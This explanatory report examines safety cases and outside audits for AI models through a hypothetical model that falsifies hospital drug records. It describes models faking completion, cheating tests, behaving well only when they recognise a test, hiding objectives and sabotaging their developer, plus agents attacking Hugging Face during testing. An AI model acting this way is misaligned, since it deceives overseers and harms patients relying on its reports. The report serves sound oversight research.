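Somebody had to approve Tolland's model before it could go on sale. Suppose this was the company's safety chief, who had to sign a statement that the model was safe enough for its customers. She was honest, had read everything her staff wrote, and knew that nobody understood the training method. Engineers in older dangerous industries have a standard form for such statements, and she could truthfully fill in only some parts of it.

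### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries from carmaking to healthcare followed.

A safety case consists of a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, an argument that smaller claims together establish it, and evidence for each smaller claim, such as test results or calculations. Someone with authority accepts the case if they judge the remaining risk tolerable. In nuclear power a regulator has a say in this decision, whereas an AI developer mostly accepts its own case.

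Suppose Tolland claims that its model will not deceive hospital staff about drug stocks in a way that injures a patient. The argument might rest on four smaller claims:

1. The model did not deceive anyone in Tolland's tests.
2. The tests resemble the work of a hospital pharmacy.
3. Where the pharmacy differs from the tests, the model is just as honest.
4. If the model does deceive someone, a person notices before a patient comes to harm.

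The safety chief has 3,000 test results and can sign the claim about them, but not the claim that the tests resemble pharmacy work, because none of them involved a pharmacy. Whether a person would notice a lie depends on the hospital, where the pharmacist has stopped counting the stock. So she has to rely mostly on the claim that the model stays honest in unfamiliar situations, which a developer would normally support by explaining how its training works.

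Feakins and his co-authors, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that safety cases for AI often lack an argument connecting the evidence to the safety claim. One published example cites evidence that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. The York group also objects that AI researchers tend to write the case at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. A case written to justify a finished product can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that any product would pass.

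Tolland could answer part of this criticism by recording its decisions from the start, including why it let agents design the training and what it did to keep them from cheating. But it could not record why the procedure is designed the way it is, because nobody knows.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases while conceding how far its own fall short. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post the company published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, thinks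 AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than those industries, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than any meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

A developer can also build a case that depends less on the alignment method. Tolland could have let its model propose drug orders but prevented it from editing the stock records. A lock on a database works whether or not anyone understands the model's training, so the safety chief could have vouched for it in the ordinary way. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it confines models to isolated computing environments and monitors what they do. But the paper adds that alignment matters more as models gain broader access in deployment. The hospital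 bought Tolland's model to run the stockroom, so each restriction would have made it less useful.

### Testing what comes out

If nobody can explain the method, the safety chief needs some other reason to trust it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics (output-focused evaluation) or look at the professors' reputations and the peer review (process-focused evaluation). Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that Bob could invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

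Nobody can account for the code of an opaque method, so the chief has to judge the method by the behaviour of the model it produced. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. At that rate, a hospital that makes 200 stock entries a day could still get a false one every five days. Even this conclusion requires the tests to be an independent, random sample of the situations that the claim covers, whereas Tolland's staff made up their tests and left out pharmacies.

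More tests would help, particularly if people outside Tolland wrote them. They would help less if the model could tell that it was being tested, because it could then pass every scenario without being honest in any hospital. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the guidelines in OpenAI's September post include tracking whether a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour.

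### Judging the process

People often accept work they can't fully check because they know something about whoever did it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review of an employee's code would catch innocent bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. If the employer has good reason to think the employee isn't trying to hide anything, the review may be enough.

Tolland has less evidence about its agents. It can check their logs for cheating and require them to describe each plan before they see the results, as the August researchers did. It can also measure how good their work is on problems where people can judge it. Carlsmith describes such an experiment with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark only the first two. Researchers train an AI on the easiest problems and test it on the middle ones, which gives them some evidence about how it would do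 on the hardest. Tolland could similarly have its agents solve alignment problems that people already understand and count how often a high-scoring method had a hidden defect. If one in twenty did, the safety chief would at least have a starting estimate of the chance that the method nobody understands has one too.

The estimate would be shaky, because the agents' methods might have more defects where people can no longer follow them. Carlsmith also warns that such experiments fail if the AI is scheming, since it can behave well on whatever people can check. He hopes that tools for reading a model's internal states will eventually reveal what it is trying to do, or at least rule out some kinds of deception.

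The training process needs checking as well as the finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, access to some of its internal records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Tolland could gather evidence for the last three much as any other developer would. The first is harder, because Tolland's engineers don't know what kind of behaviour their procedure favours, whereas an ordinary developer can examine what its training rewards and ask whether it would ever reward lying.

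### Asking another AI

Tolland might have a different AI system check the method. This is a form of scalable oversight, which uses AI to extend what people can evaluate. An AI can split a hard question into easier ones for people to answer, or two AIs can argue opposite sides before a human judge. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far these techniques can go. A large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to assess new research in string theory, even if the work were cut into small pieces and AIs debated the main points for them. Human physicists might similarly struggle to assess superhuman physics, although he expects research at the level of the best human experts to be considerably easier to check.

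If the checker explains the method well enough for the safety chief's engineers to confirm the explanation, the method is no longer opaque and she can write an ordinary safety case. If it only reports that it found nothing wrong, she can sign a statement saying so, but she now needs grounds for trusting the checker. She would want to know what share of real flaws it finds, and whether it tends to miss the same ones as the agents that designed the method.

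### Whether reliability is enough

Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light because eyesight is reliable. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this idea to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. It lists four sources of reliability: verification and validation (checking that the program does what its designers specified and that its results fit the world), robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

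In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends this theory, computational reliabilism, to algorithms in general. Advocates of transparency hold that access to an algorithm's inner workings justifies believing its output, while Durán looks for justification outside the algorithm, in the methods, measurements, expert skills and research practices that people use to make algorithms reliable. One of his examples is an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. He argues that transparency would justify believing its verdicts, whereas his approach would show that the algorithm is unreliable and so would not justify believing them. If he is right, seeing how a system works isn't always enough to justify trusting it.

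This is the best philosophical defence available to Tolland, and medicine offers some support for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a system's reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that new information can override. A doctor who uses a reliable AI system to spot fractures has such reasons even if she can't say how it reads the image.

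But Tolland's method does badly on the four sources of reliability. The engineers can verify that the code runs as written, and they can test its robustness by training several models with slightly different settings. The method has no history of use, because this is its first release, and there are experts on alignment in general but none on this method. Computational reliabilism can justify relying on an opaque method with a good record, but it gives little support to the first company to sell a product that depends on a new one.

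The standard also has to fit the stakes. Under Durán's working definition, an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. That might be enough for recommending films, but a pharmacy needs a model that almost never falsifies the records. Showing this would take a much longer track record than showing that the model is usually honest.

Even a long record might not carry over to the next model. Suppose Tolland's method works on 20 models over three years, and the company then applies it to a far more capable one. The record is excellent if the relevant process is "training a model with this method", but there is no record if it is "training a model of this capability with this method". Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any event belongs to many types of process, and some are more reliable than others. With aspirin, people could reasonably assume that next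 year's patients would have much the same bodies as this year's. Tolland would need to know what makes the alignment method work to decide which type of process is relevant.

Results so far are mixed. The August team's methods carried over to larger models, but the April team's possibly flawed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost nothing. Neither team tested a jump to a model more capable than its human overseers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. In effect, developers would have to reconsider at each limit whether the old evidence still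 applies.

### How honest research could produce a false assurance

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), argues that a developer could gather all this evidence in good faith and still be confidently wrong. The paper examines a plan in which AI agents and human researchers together develop alignment methods for a more capable agent. They then estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

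The risk estimate is called an overall safety assessment, and a safety case is one form it can take. For the plan to succeed, the assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated. Of the assessments that put the risk at 1%, about one in 100 should turn out to be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail even if the agents have no bad intentions, because their results could look convincing while containing serious errors that reviewers miss. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents sabotage the research and that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, people would at least know that they had failed.

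Such errors are likely, they argue, because alignment research depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. Proving a theorem doesn't qualify, because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Neither does spotting a bus in a photograph, because people do it well even though they would struggle to write down the criteria.

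Alignment researchers can't avoid judgements of this kind. They can't safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious damage, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and have to decide how much to infer from them. They must also combine many results into a single estimate of risk, even though the results may share false assumptions.

Human scientists make bad judgements too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. In most fields, later work catches such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on that, because if an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

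They give five reasons why errors in automated research would be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents that share training data and parameters tend to make similar mistakes. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and struggle to see how the results are connected. Finally, some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, as in Tolland's case.

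Research agents may one day also design the measures people use to judge alignment. Humans chose the score in the April experiment. Any flaw in a measure that agents designed would affect all the research that used it. Tolland avoided this problem because its staff wrote the test scenarios themselves.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents to do these tasks reliably. One is to train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. But if nobody can judge the harder task, a developer can't measure whether the skill has carried over and would need a good theory of how models generalise. The other is scalable oversight, which still leaves people with some difficult judgements. Its present forms also have no satisfactory way to recombine partial answers whose errors are related.

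This argument is about future systems, and the evidence for it is still thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But they concede that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today. No experiment has yet compared how many serious errors survive review in automated versus human alignment research. Their point about strange mistakes has the most support so far, because the April researchers did not predict several of the tricks their agents used to raise their scores.

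The argument also depends on high stakes. If a model's worst mistakes are small and visible, its developer can learn from them after release, as software companies do. The flaw in Tolland's case became visible only because the shortage caused a stroke. A lie that caused no visible harm might have gone unnoticed for years.

### When checks fail together

A simple model shows how much the point about related errors matters. Suppose that Tolland's method has a serious flaw and two AI systems check it, each with probability *p* of missing the flaw. With probability *c*, the checkers share a blind spot, so that either both miss the flaw or both find it. Otherwise they work independently. The probability that both miss it is

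*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*²

If *p* is 0.1 and the checks are independent (*c* = 0), both miss the flaw one time in 100. If *c* is 0.3, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037, almost four times as often. Someone who assumed independence would sign off on a 1% risk of missing the flaw when the actual risk was 3.7%. Once the first checker has missed the flaw, the second has a 37% chance of missing it too, rather than the 10% expected if the checks were independent.

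It is natural to respond by adding more checks. For ten checks that share the blind spot, *p*² becomes *p*¹⁰, and the results are as follows:

| Share of cases with a common blind spot (*c*) | Two checks both miss | Ten checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the checks were independent, ten passes would be very strong evidence. With *c* at 0.3, eight extra checks reduce the risk only from 3.7% to 3%, and more checks can't bring it lower, because they all miss the problem whenever their shared blind spot matters. Adding one check of a really different kind would reduce the risk more than adding a hundred of the same kind.

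Bowkis and colleagues make the same point using the example of ten research papers, each giving some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very low. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave and the theory is wrong, the risk is much higher, even though no paper misreported its results. They add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are, and that a new ability in the model can undermine many results at once.

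Nobody knows *c*. Developers can guess that two copies of the same model will share more blind spots than a human and a model will, but to estimate the number they would need a collection of methods with known flaws and a count of how often the checks missed the same flaws. Tolland could plant such flaws itself, but only ones that people understand, and the checks might more often miss the same flaws when people don't understand them. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian networks as one technique that researchers have proposed for safety cases. These diagrams represent which pieces of evidence depend on which, but somebody still has to supply the dependencies.

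Tolland's 3,000 tests have the same weakness. A small group of employees wrote them, probably with similar ideas about where a model might lie, and none of them thought of pharmacies. The safety chief should treat the passes as far fewer than 3,000 independent pieces of evidence, though she can't say how many fewer.

### What developers must publish

Two US state laws and a voluntary EU code call for developers of the most advanced models to publish information about their safety work. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January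 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models.

Under the Californian law, a developer has to describe its procedures and summarise its evidence, but need not explain why a safeguard works. Tolland could comply by reporting that AI agents had designed its training and that the model had passed its tests. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Tolland would therefore have to be careful about claiming to know that its training prevents such a risk, but it could stay silent about how little it understands.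 The New York act has much the same requirements, so Tolland could stay silent under it too.

The European code comes closer to requiring an explanation. Developers who sign it must justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the code and the Californian law, includes this commitment in nearly the same words. The commitment is hard to meet for an opaque method, because no human can say when the method would stop working.

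Tolland could still write a justification that lists new tools, a more capable successor and the discovery of a successful attack as conditions that would reopen the question. Nobody could have listed "a missing delivery in a pharmacy", but the company could argue that this condition was not reasonably foreseeable. A lenient regulator might accept the list, while a strict one could reply that a developer who doesn't know what its safeguard depends on has not justified the risk. Whether the code amounts to a demand for understanding therefore depends on how the EU's AI Office, which oversees it, reads such a justification.

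OpenAI's framework contains a better rule, which covers dangerous capabilities rather than safeguards. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a dangerous capability threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. If Tolland applied the same caution to safeguards, it would assume that its training fails wherever it has not shown that the training works. The safety chief would then have to justify selling the model to hospitals without relying on its honesty there.

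The framework also commits OpenAI to finding the root cause of safety incidents. According to the Wallstreetcn article, the September guidelines call for researchers to experiment by removing part of the training, or by having the model repeat its behaviour many times, to find out how a fault arose. Such experiments could work on an opaque method. After the stroke, Tolland could retrain the model without one component and learn that the component matters, though it might still not learn why.

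None of these rules was written for cases like the stroke. OpenAI defines the risks its framework covers to include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that endangers hospital patients one at a time, without anyone noticing, might never fall under it. For harms of that size, the developer will probably disclose its account only if a customer, a court or an auditor demands it.

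The rules also differ in how precisely they say who must answer. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place the duties on the developer as a company. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the management of risk. OpenAI's framework makes an American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". In Bovens's terms, this identifies an actor that a forum can call to account. The forum would still want to know whether those directors can stop a release, and whether they know enough to have a reason to.

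### Signing without control

Tolland's safety chief could truthfully sign something like this:

> The model passed all 3,000 of our tests. Nobody can explain why the training works or predict where it will fail. We have not tested the model in a pharmacy. Other AI systems found no flaw in the method, but they may share its designers' blind spots. I recommend that nobody rely on the model's honesty where an undetected lie could injure someone.

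The statement is useful to a hospital that reads it, but Tolland might withhold it, sell the model to everyone and, after the stroke, point out that a qualified officer had approved the release.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operators of complex automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had limited control over it, rather than the system or its makers. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of these accidents focused on the errors of operators and pilots and paid less attention to the design of the systems that had confused them.

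Elish wrote about people who operate machines, and the safety chief is further from the accident. Unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft, the safety chief can also say no beforehand. If she really can refuse, the reasoning about tracing applies to her as it does to the other managers, and blaming her may be fair. But if the launch date was fixed before she saw the results, or if the company would have replaced her for refusing, her signature mainly protects the people who made the decision.

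Even a real power to refuse may not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, including noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff. An opaque method makes the reviewer's job harder still. When every test passes and nobody can follow the method, she has no specific objection to raise, so she will almost never use a veto that depends on finding a fault in the method.

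OpenAI's September guidelines deal better with who has the power to stop a training run than with what those people can know about it. According to the Wallstreetcn article, a member of another team looks for flaws in each safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the team responsible for the training has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, and any one of them can stop the run. The leader in charge of the training answers for the safety case in performance reviews. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but its internal tests had found misbehaviour in that model, whereas Tolland's tests found none.

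The dissenting report looks like the most useful part for an opaque method, because its author can challenge the assumptions around the method without understanding the training. She can ask why no test takes place in a pharmacy, or whether the AI checkers are copies of the agents that designed the method. The leaders could also decide before they see any results which uses they will forbid if nobody can explain the training, so that refusing does not depend on someone finding a fault at the last minute.

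Green would place the burden on the institution by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Both would be open to public review. A developer could likewise show evidence that its safety reviewers' oversight works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. Tolland could slip safety cases with hidden errors into its safety chief's ordinary work and record how many she approves. If she approves most of them, Tolland should stop counting her signature as a safeguard.

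## What an outside auditor can check

Tolland's safety chief worked for the company that wanted to sell the model, so a hospital had good reason to want a second opinion. An audit is an independent party's check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices. Suppose Tolland had hired an audit firm before the release, and the firm's lead auditor was competent, honest and free to look wherever he liked. He could have learned a great deal about the company and the model, and he might have caught the flaw that later caused the stroke. But he would have been no more able than Tolland's engineers to explain why the training worked.

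### From the claim to the opinion

An auditor first needs a claim specific enough to turn out false, and "Our model is safe" is too vague. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a more precise claim about the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It says there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Tolland's auditor might examine the claim that the model will falsify no more than one in 100,000 stock records in a hospital pharmacy.

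The next step is to agree on access. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did an external review of the Anthropic report. Anthropic gave it unredacted copies of the report and of another Anthropic team's draft internal review, answered its questions in writing, and let it interview key employees. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version omits. Readers can't check such material, so it helps that METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on it.

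Tolland's auditor would ask for the model itself, the training code, the logs of the AI agents that designed the method, and the records of the decision to release. To protect its trade secrets, Tolland might make him work on its premises or on a monitored computer.

He then reruns a sample of Tolland's 3,000 scenarios to confirm that the company ran them as it described. He also writes new scenarios and keeps them from Tolland, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. He decides what will count as a failure before he sees any results, and he checks that the model he is testing is the one customers will get. He also interviews staff to find out whether the company makes decisions the way its documents describe.

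Finally, he issues an opinion, which should state what he examined, what he left out, how confident he is and what reservations he has, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. Tolland may correct factual errors in the draft but may not negotiate the conclusion. If Tolland has refused him access without a good reason, he should count that against Tolland, as financial auditors do.

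### Procedures, behaviour and reasons

An outside auditor can examine how Tolland works and how its model behaves, but not why the training method produces that behaviour.

An outside auditor can audit Tolland's procedures as he would any other company's. He can find out who approved the release, whether that person could really have refused, and whether managers had set the launch date before the results came in. He can compare what the agents did with what they had said they would do, and see how hard the staff looked for cheating. He can also establish what Tolland doesn't know. If no document explains the method and no employee can, he can tell customers, since Tolland's sales department might not.

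An outside auditor can test a model's behaviour without knowing how it was trained. The main danger is that the auditor tests a different system from the one the customer uses. A developer has many versions of a model, and may show the auditor the best behaved one. Even an identical model can become riskier when a customer connects it to new tools. A model that only answers questions about a hospital's drug stocks can give a wrong answer, but one connected to the hospital's records could also edit them. An auditor would be wrong to vouch for the second based on tests of the first, even if the results were accurate.

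With an ordinary method, the auditor could also examine the developer's explanation. If Tolland claimed that its training had rewarded the model for reporting bad news in every kind of record-keeping, he could check that against the training data. He could then try the model on a kind of record-keeping that the data left out. Without an explanation, he has no claim to check and no prediction to test. More access doesn't help, because Tolland isn't withholding anything.

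He could try to work out the explanation himself, perhaps by removing parts of the training and watching what changes. But this would be research, and his firm probably has fewer specialists and less computing power than Tolland, whose engineers have already failed.

The limits are similar after an accident, though an outsider can still establish a good deal about what AI systems did and what they appeared to be aiming at. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were being tested for hacking ability. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It also judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

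An investigator with good records could do the same for the hospital. She could establish when the model altered the stock figures and what reasoning it wrote down at the time. If it had written that a visible shortage would count against it, the patient would have at least a partial explanation. The investigator still couldn't tell her why the training had failed to prevent this. She would also need someone to have kept the records, and an auditor can check that they are being kept before anything goes wrong.

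### What 3,000 passes establish

Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of the situations that the claim covers, and the test scenarios are an independent random sample of those situations. The chance that it passes all 3,000 is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is about 5%, and the chance is smaller if the rate is higher. A perfect score on 3,000 trials therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about one failure in 1,000. In general, with no failures in *n* independent trials, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

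A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but if customers use the model 10 million times, it still allows 10,000 failures. The perfect score doesn't show that there will be that many, but it can't rule them out. Models with much lower failure rates would usually pass all the tests and still fail often enough to matter:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 3,000 tests | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
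|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

To support the claim about one false record in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 independent scenarios without a failure. An AI system could generate that many, but someone would have to check that they were realistic and really differed from one another.

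An auditor can learn much more about a particular danger by testing it directly than by sampling entries at random. Suppose a delivery goes missing in one of every 500 stock entries. A random sample of 3,000 entries would contain only about six such cases. If the auditor instead writes 300 scenarios with missing deliveries and the model handles them all honestly, the upper bound on its failure rate in these cases is about 1%. Missing deliveries would then lead to at most about one false record in 50,000 entries.

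But the auditor has to think of missing deliveries before he can check for them. A developer that understands its method can tell him where the method is likely to be weak, as Wen and colleagues could have done for the one that depended on the model's untrained guesses. Tolland can't, so the auditor has to rely on his knowledge of hospitals and on luck. One good reason to hire an outsider is that, by asking which customers have placed orders, he might well think of pharmacies when Tolland's own staff did not.

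#### When the bound lapses

The calculation applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million uses are of a kind the tests left out. The model could fail in all 100,000 of those uses, because the tests put no limit on its failure rate there. Adding 0.1% of the remaining uses gives a worst case of about 110,000 failures instead of 10,000. The model would probably do better than that, but estimating how much better requires a reason to think that its good behaviour carries over to new situations. The test results don't provide one, and Tolland has no explanation that could.

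The bound also no longer holds if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. If it recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 scenarios as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use. The bound then rises to 1%, which allows up to 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises all the scenarios as tests, there is no bound. The auditor can make his scenarios more lifelike, or look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. He would most like to know whether the training rewarded the model for honesty or for behaving well whenever it seemed to be tested, but nobody can tell him that when the method is opaque.

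### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors can also look for a model's objectives, which might reveal a danger that no scenario triggers. Researchers have tested whether auditors can find these objectives by planting some in models and asking other people to identify them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such exercise. The researchers chose an objective involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They taught a language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, so it had apparently acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

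Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model. Three had its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used tools that pick out concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective. Because only one team worked without the weights and data, the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to access, or whether the weights or the data mattered more. The result is still a reason for an auditor to insist on both.

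The result is encouraging for the audit of Tolland's model, because the teams examined what the training had produced and didn't need the developers to explain the training itself. However, people had designed the objective and could describe it in a sentence, and part of the evidence for it was in readable documents. An opaque method might leave a model with tendencies that nobody has a name for, and the reason for them might not be written anywhere in the data.

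A later study was closer to a real audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that was working against the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. They also included two versions without this training. Petri, the automated tool that the August researchers also used, probed all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts.

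Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

The AI auditing agent did much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores clearly pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the other two's sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into one report. All five models misbehaved in scattered ways, so a few flagrant cases hardly moved the averages. Bowman found those cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet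 4.5, which misbehaves less.

Tolland's record of 3,000 passes is also a summary, so an auditor should read some of the transcripts behind it, starting with the strangest. A model can do something alarming in a scenario that the scoring program marks as a pass.

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful one would be. In one transcript, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. It then considered whether the request was a test, noted that good behaviour in a test might earn it more freedom later, and refused to do anything wrong. Someone who looked only at its actions would have found no fault. Bowman's test therefore shows that an audit can find sabotage in models that don't try to hide it, but not whether an audit would find it in models that do. The test also covered only five models and had only one auditor, who worked for the company.

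### Auditors who rely on AI

No human auditor could read everything that a large audit now produces, so audit firms will use AI agents too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Anthropic has also used its agents on real models, where one agent found some of the odd behaviours that the company described when it released Claude 4.

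An auditor may understand his agent no better than Tolland understands its training. He can still measure how often it works, and this tells him how much a clean result is worth. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that Tolland's model has a serious hidden fault. He runs an agent that finds 70% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance of a fault is now

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

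This is an improvement, but the 70% figure is uncertain. With only ten planted behaviours, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. More importantly, the figure covers only faults that people understand well enough to plant.

The usual independence rules are meant to stop auditors from being lenient. An auditor should not own shares in the company, depend on it for much of his income, or have recently worked there, and his fee should not depend on his findings. These rules don't stop him from making the same mistakes as the developer. If his agent is a copy of the same model as the Tolland agents that designed the method, they will probably miss the same errors, and the second opinion adds less than it appears to.

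An independent audit would therefore need tools that are also somewhat independent. The auditor could use a model from another developer, although few companies make models good enough for the work, and those models may have been trained on much of the same data. He could keep his test cases and scoring methods from Tolland. He could also ask people to read a random sample of what the agent passed, as well as what it flagged. At a minimum, his report should name the AI systems he used, who made them, and what share of planted faults they found. A hospital could then see when a developer's product had in effect been used to test itself and score the results.

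### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far to rely on it. In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion, given the time and access available.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees and does | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Questions several versions of the model, reads selected internal documents, relies on statements by staff | Concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
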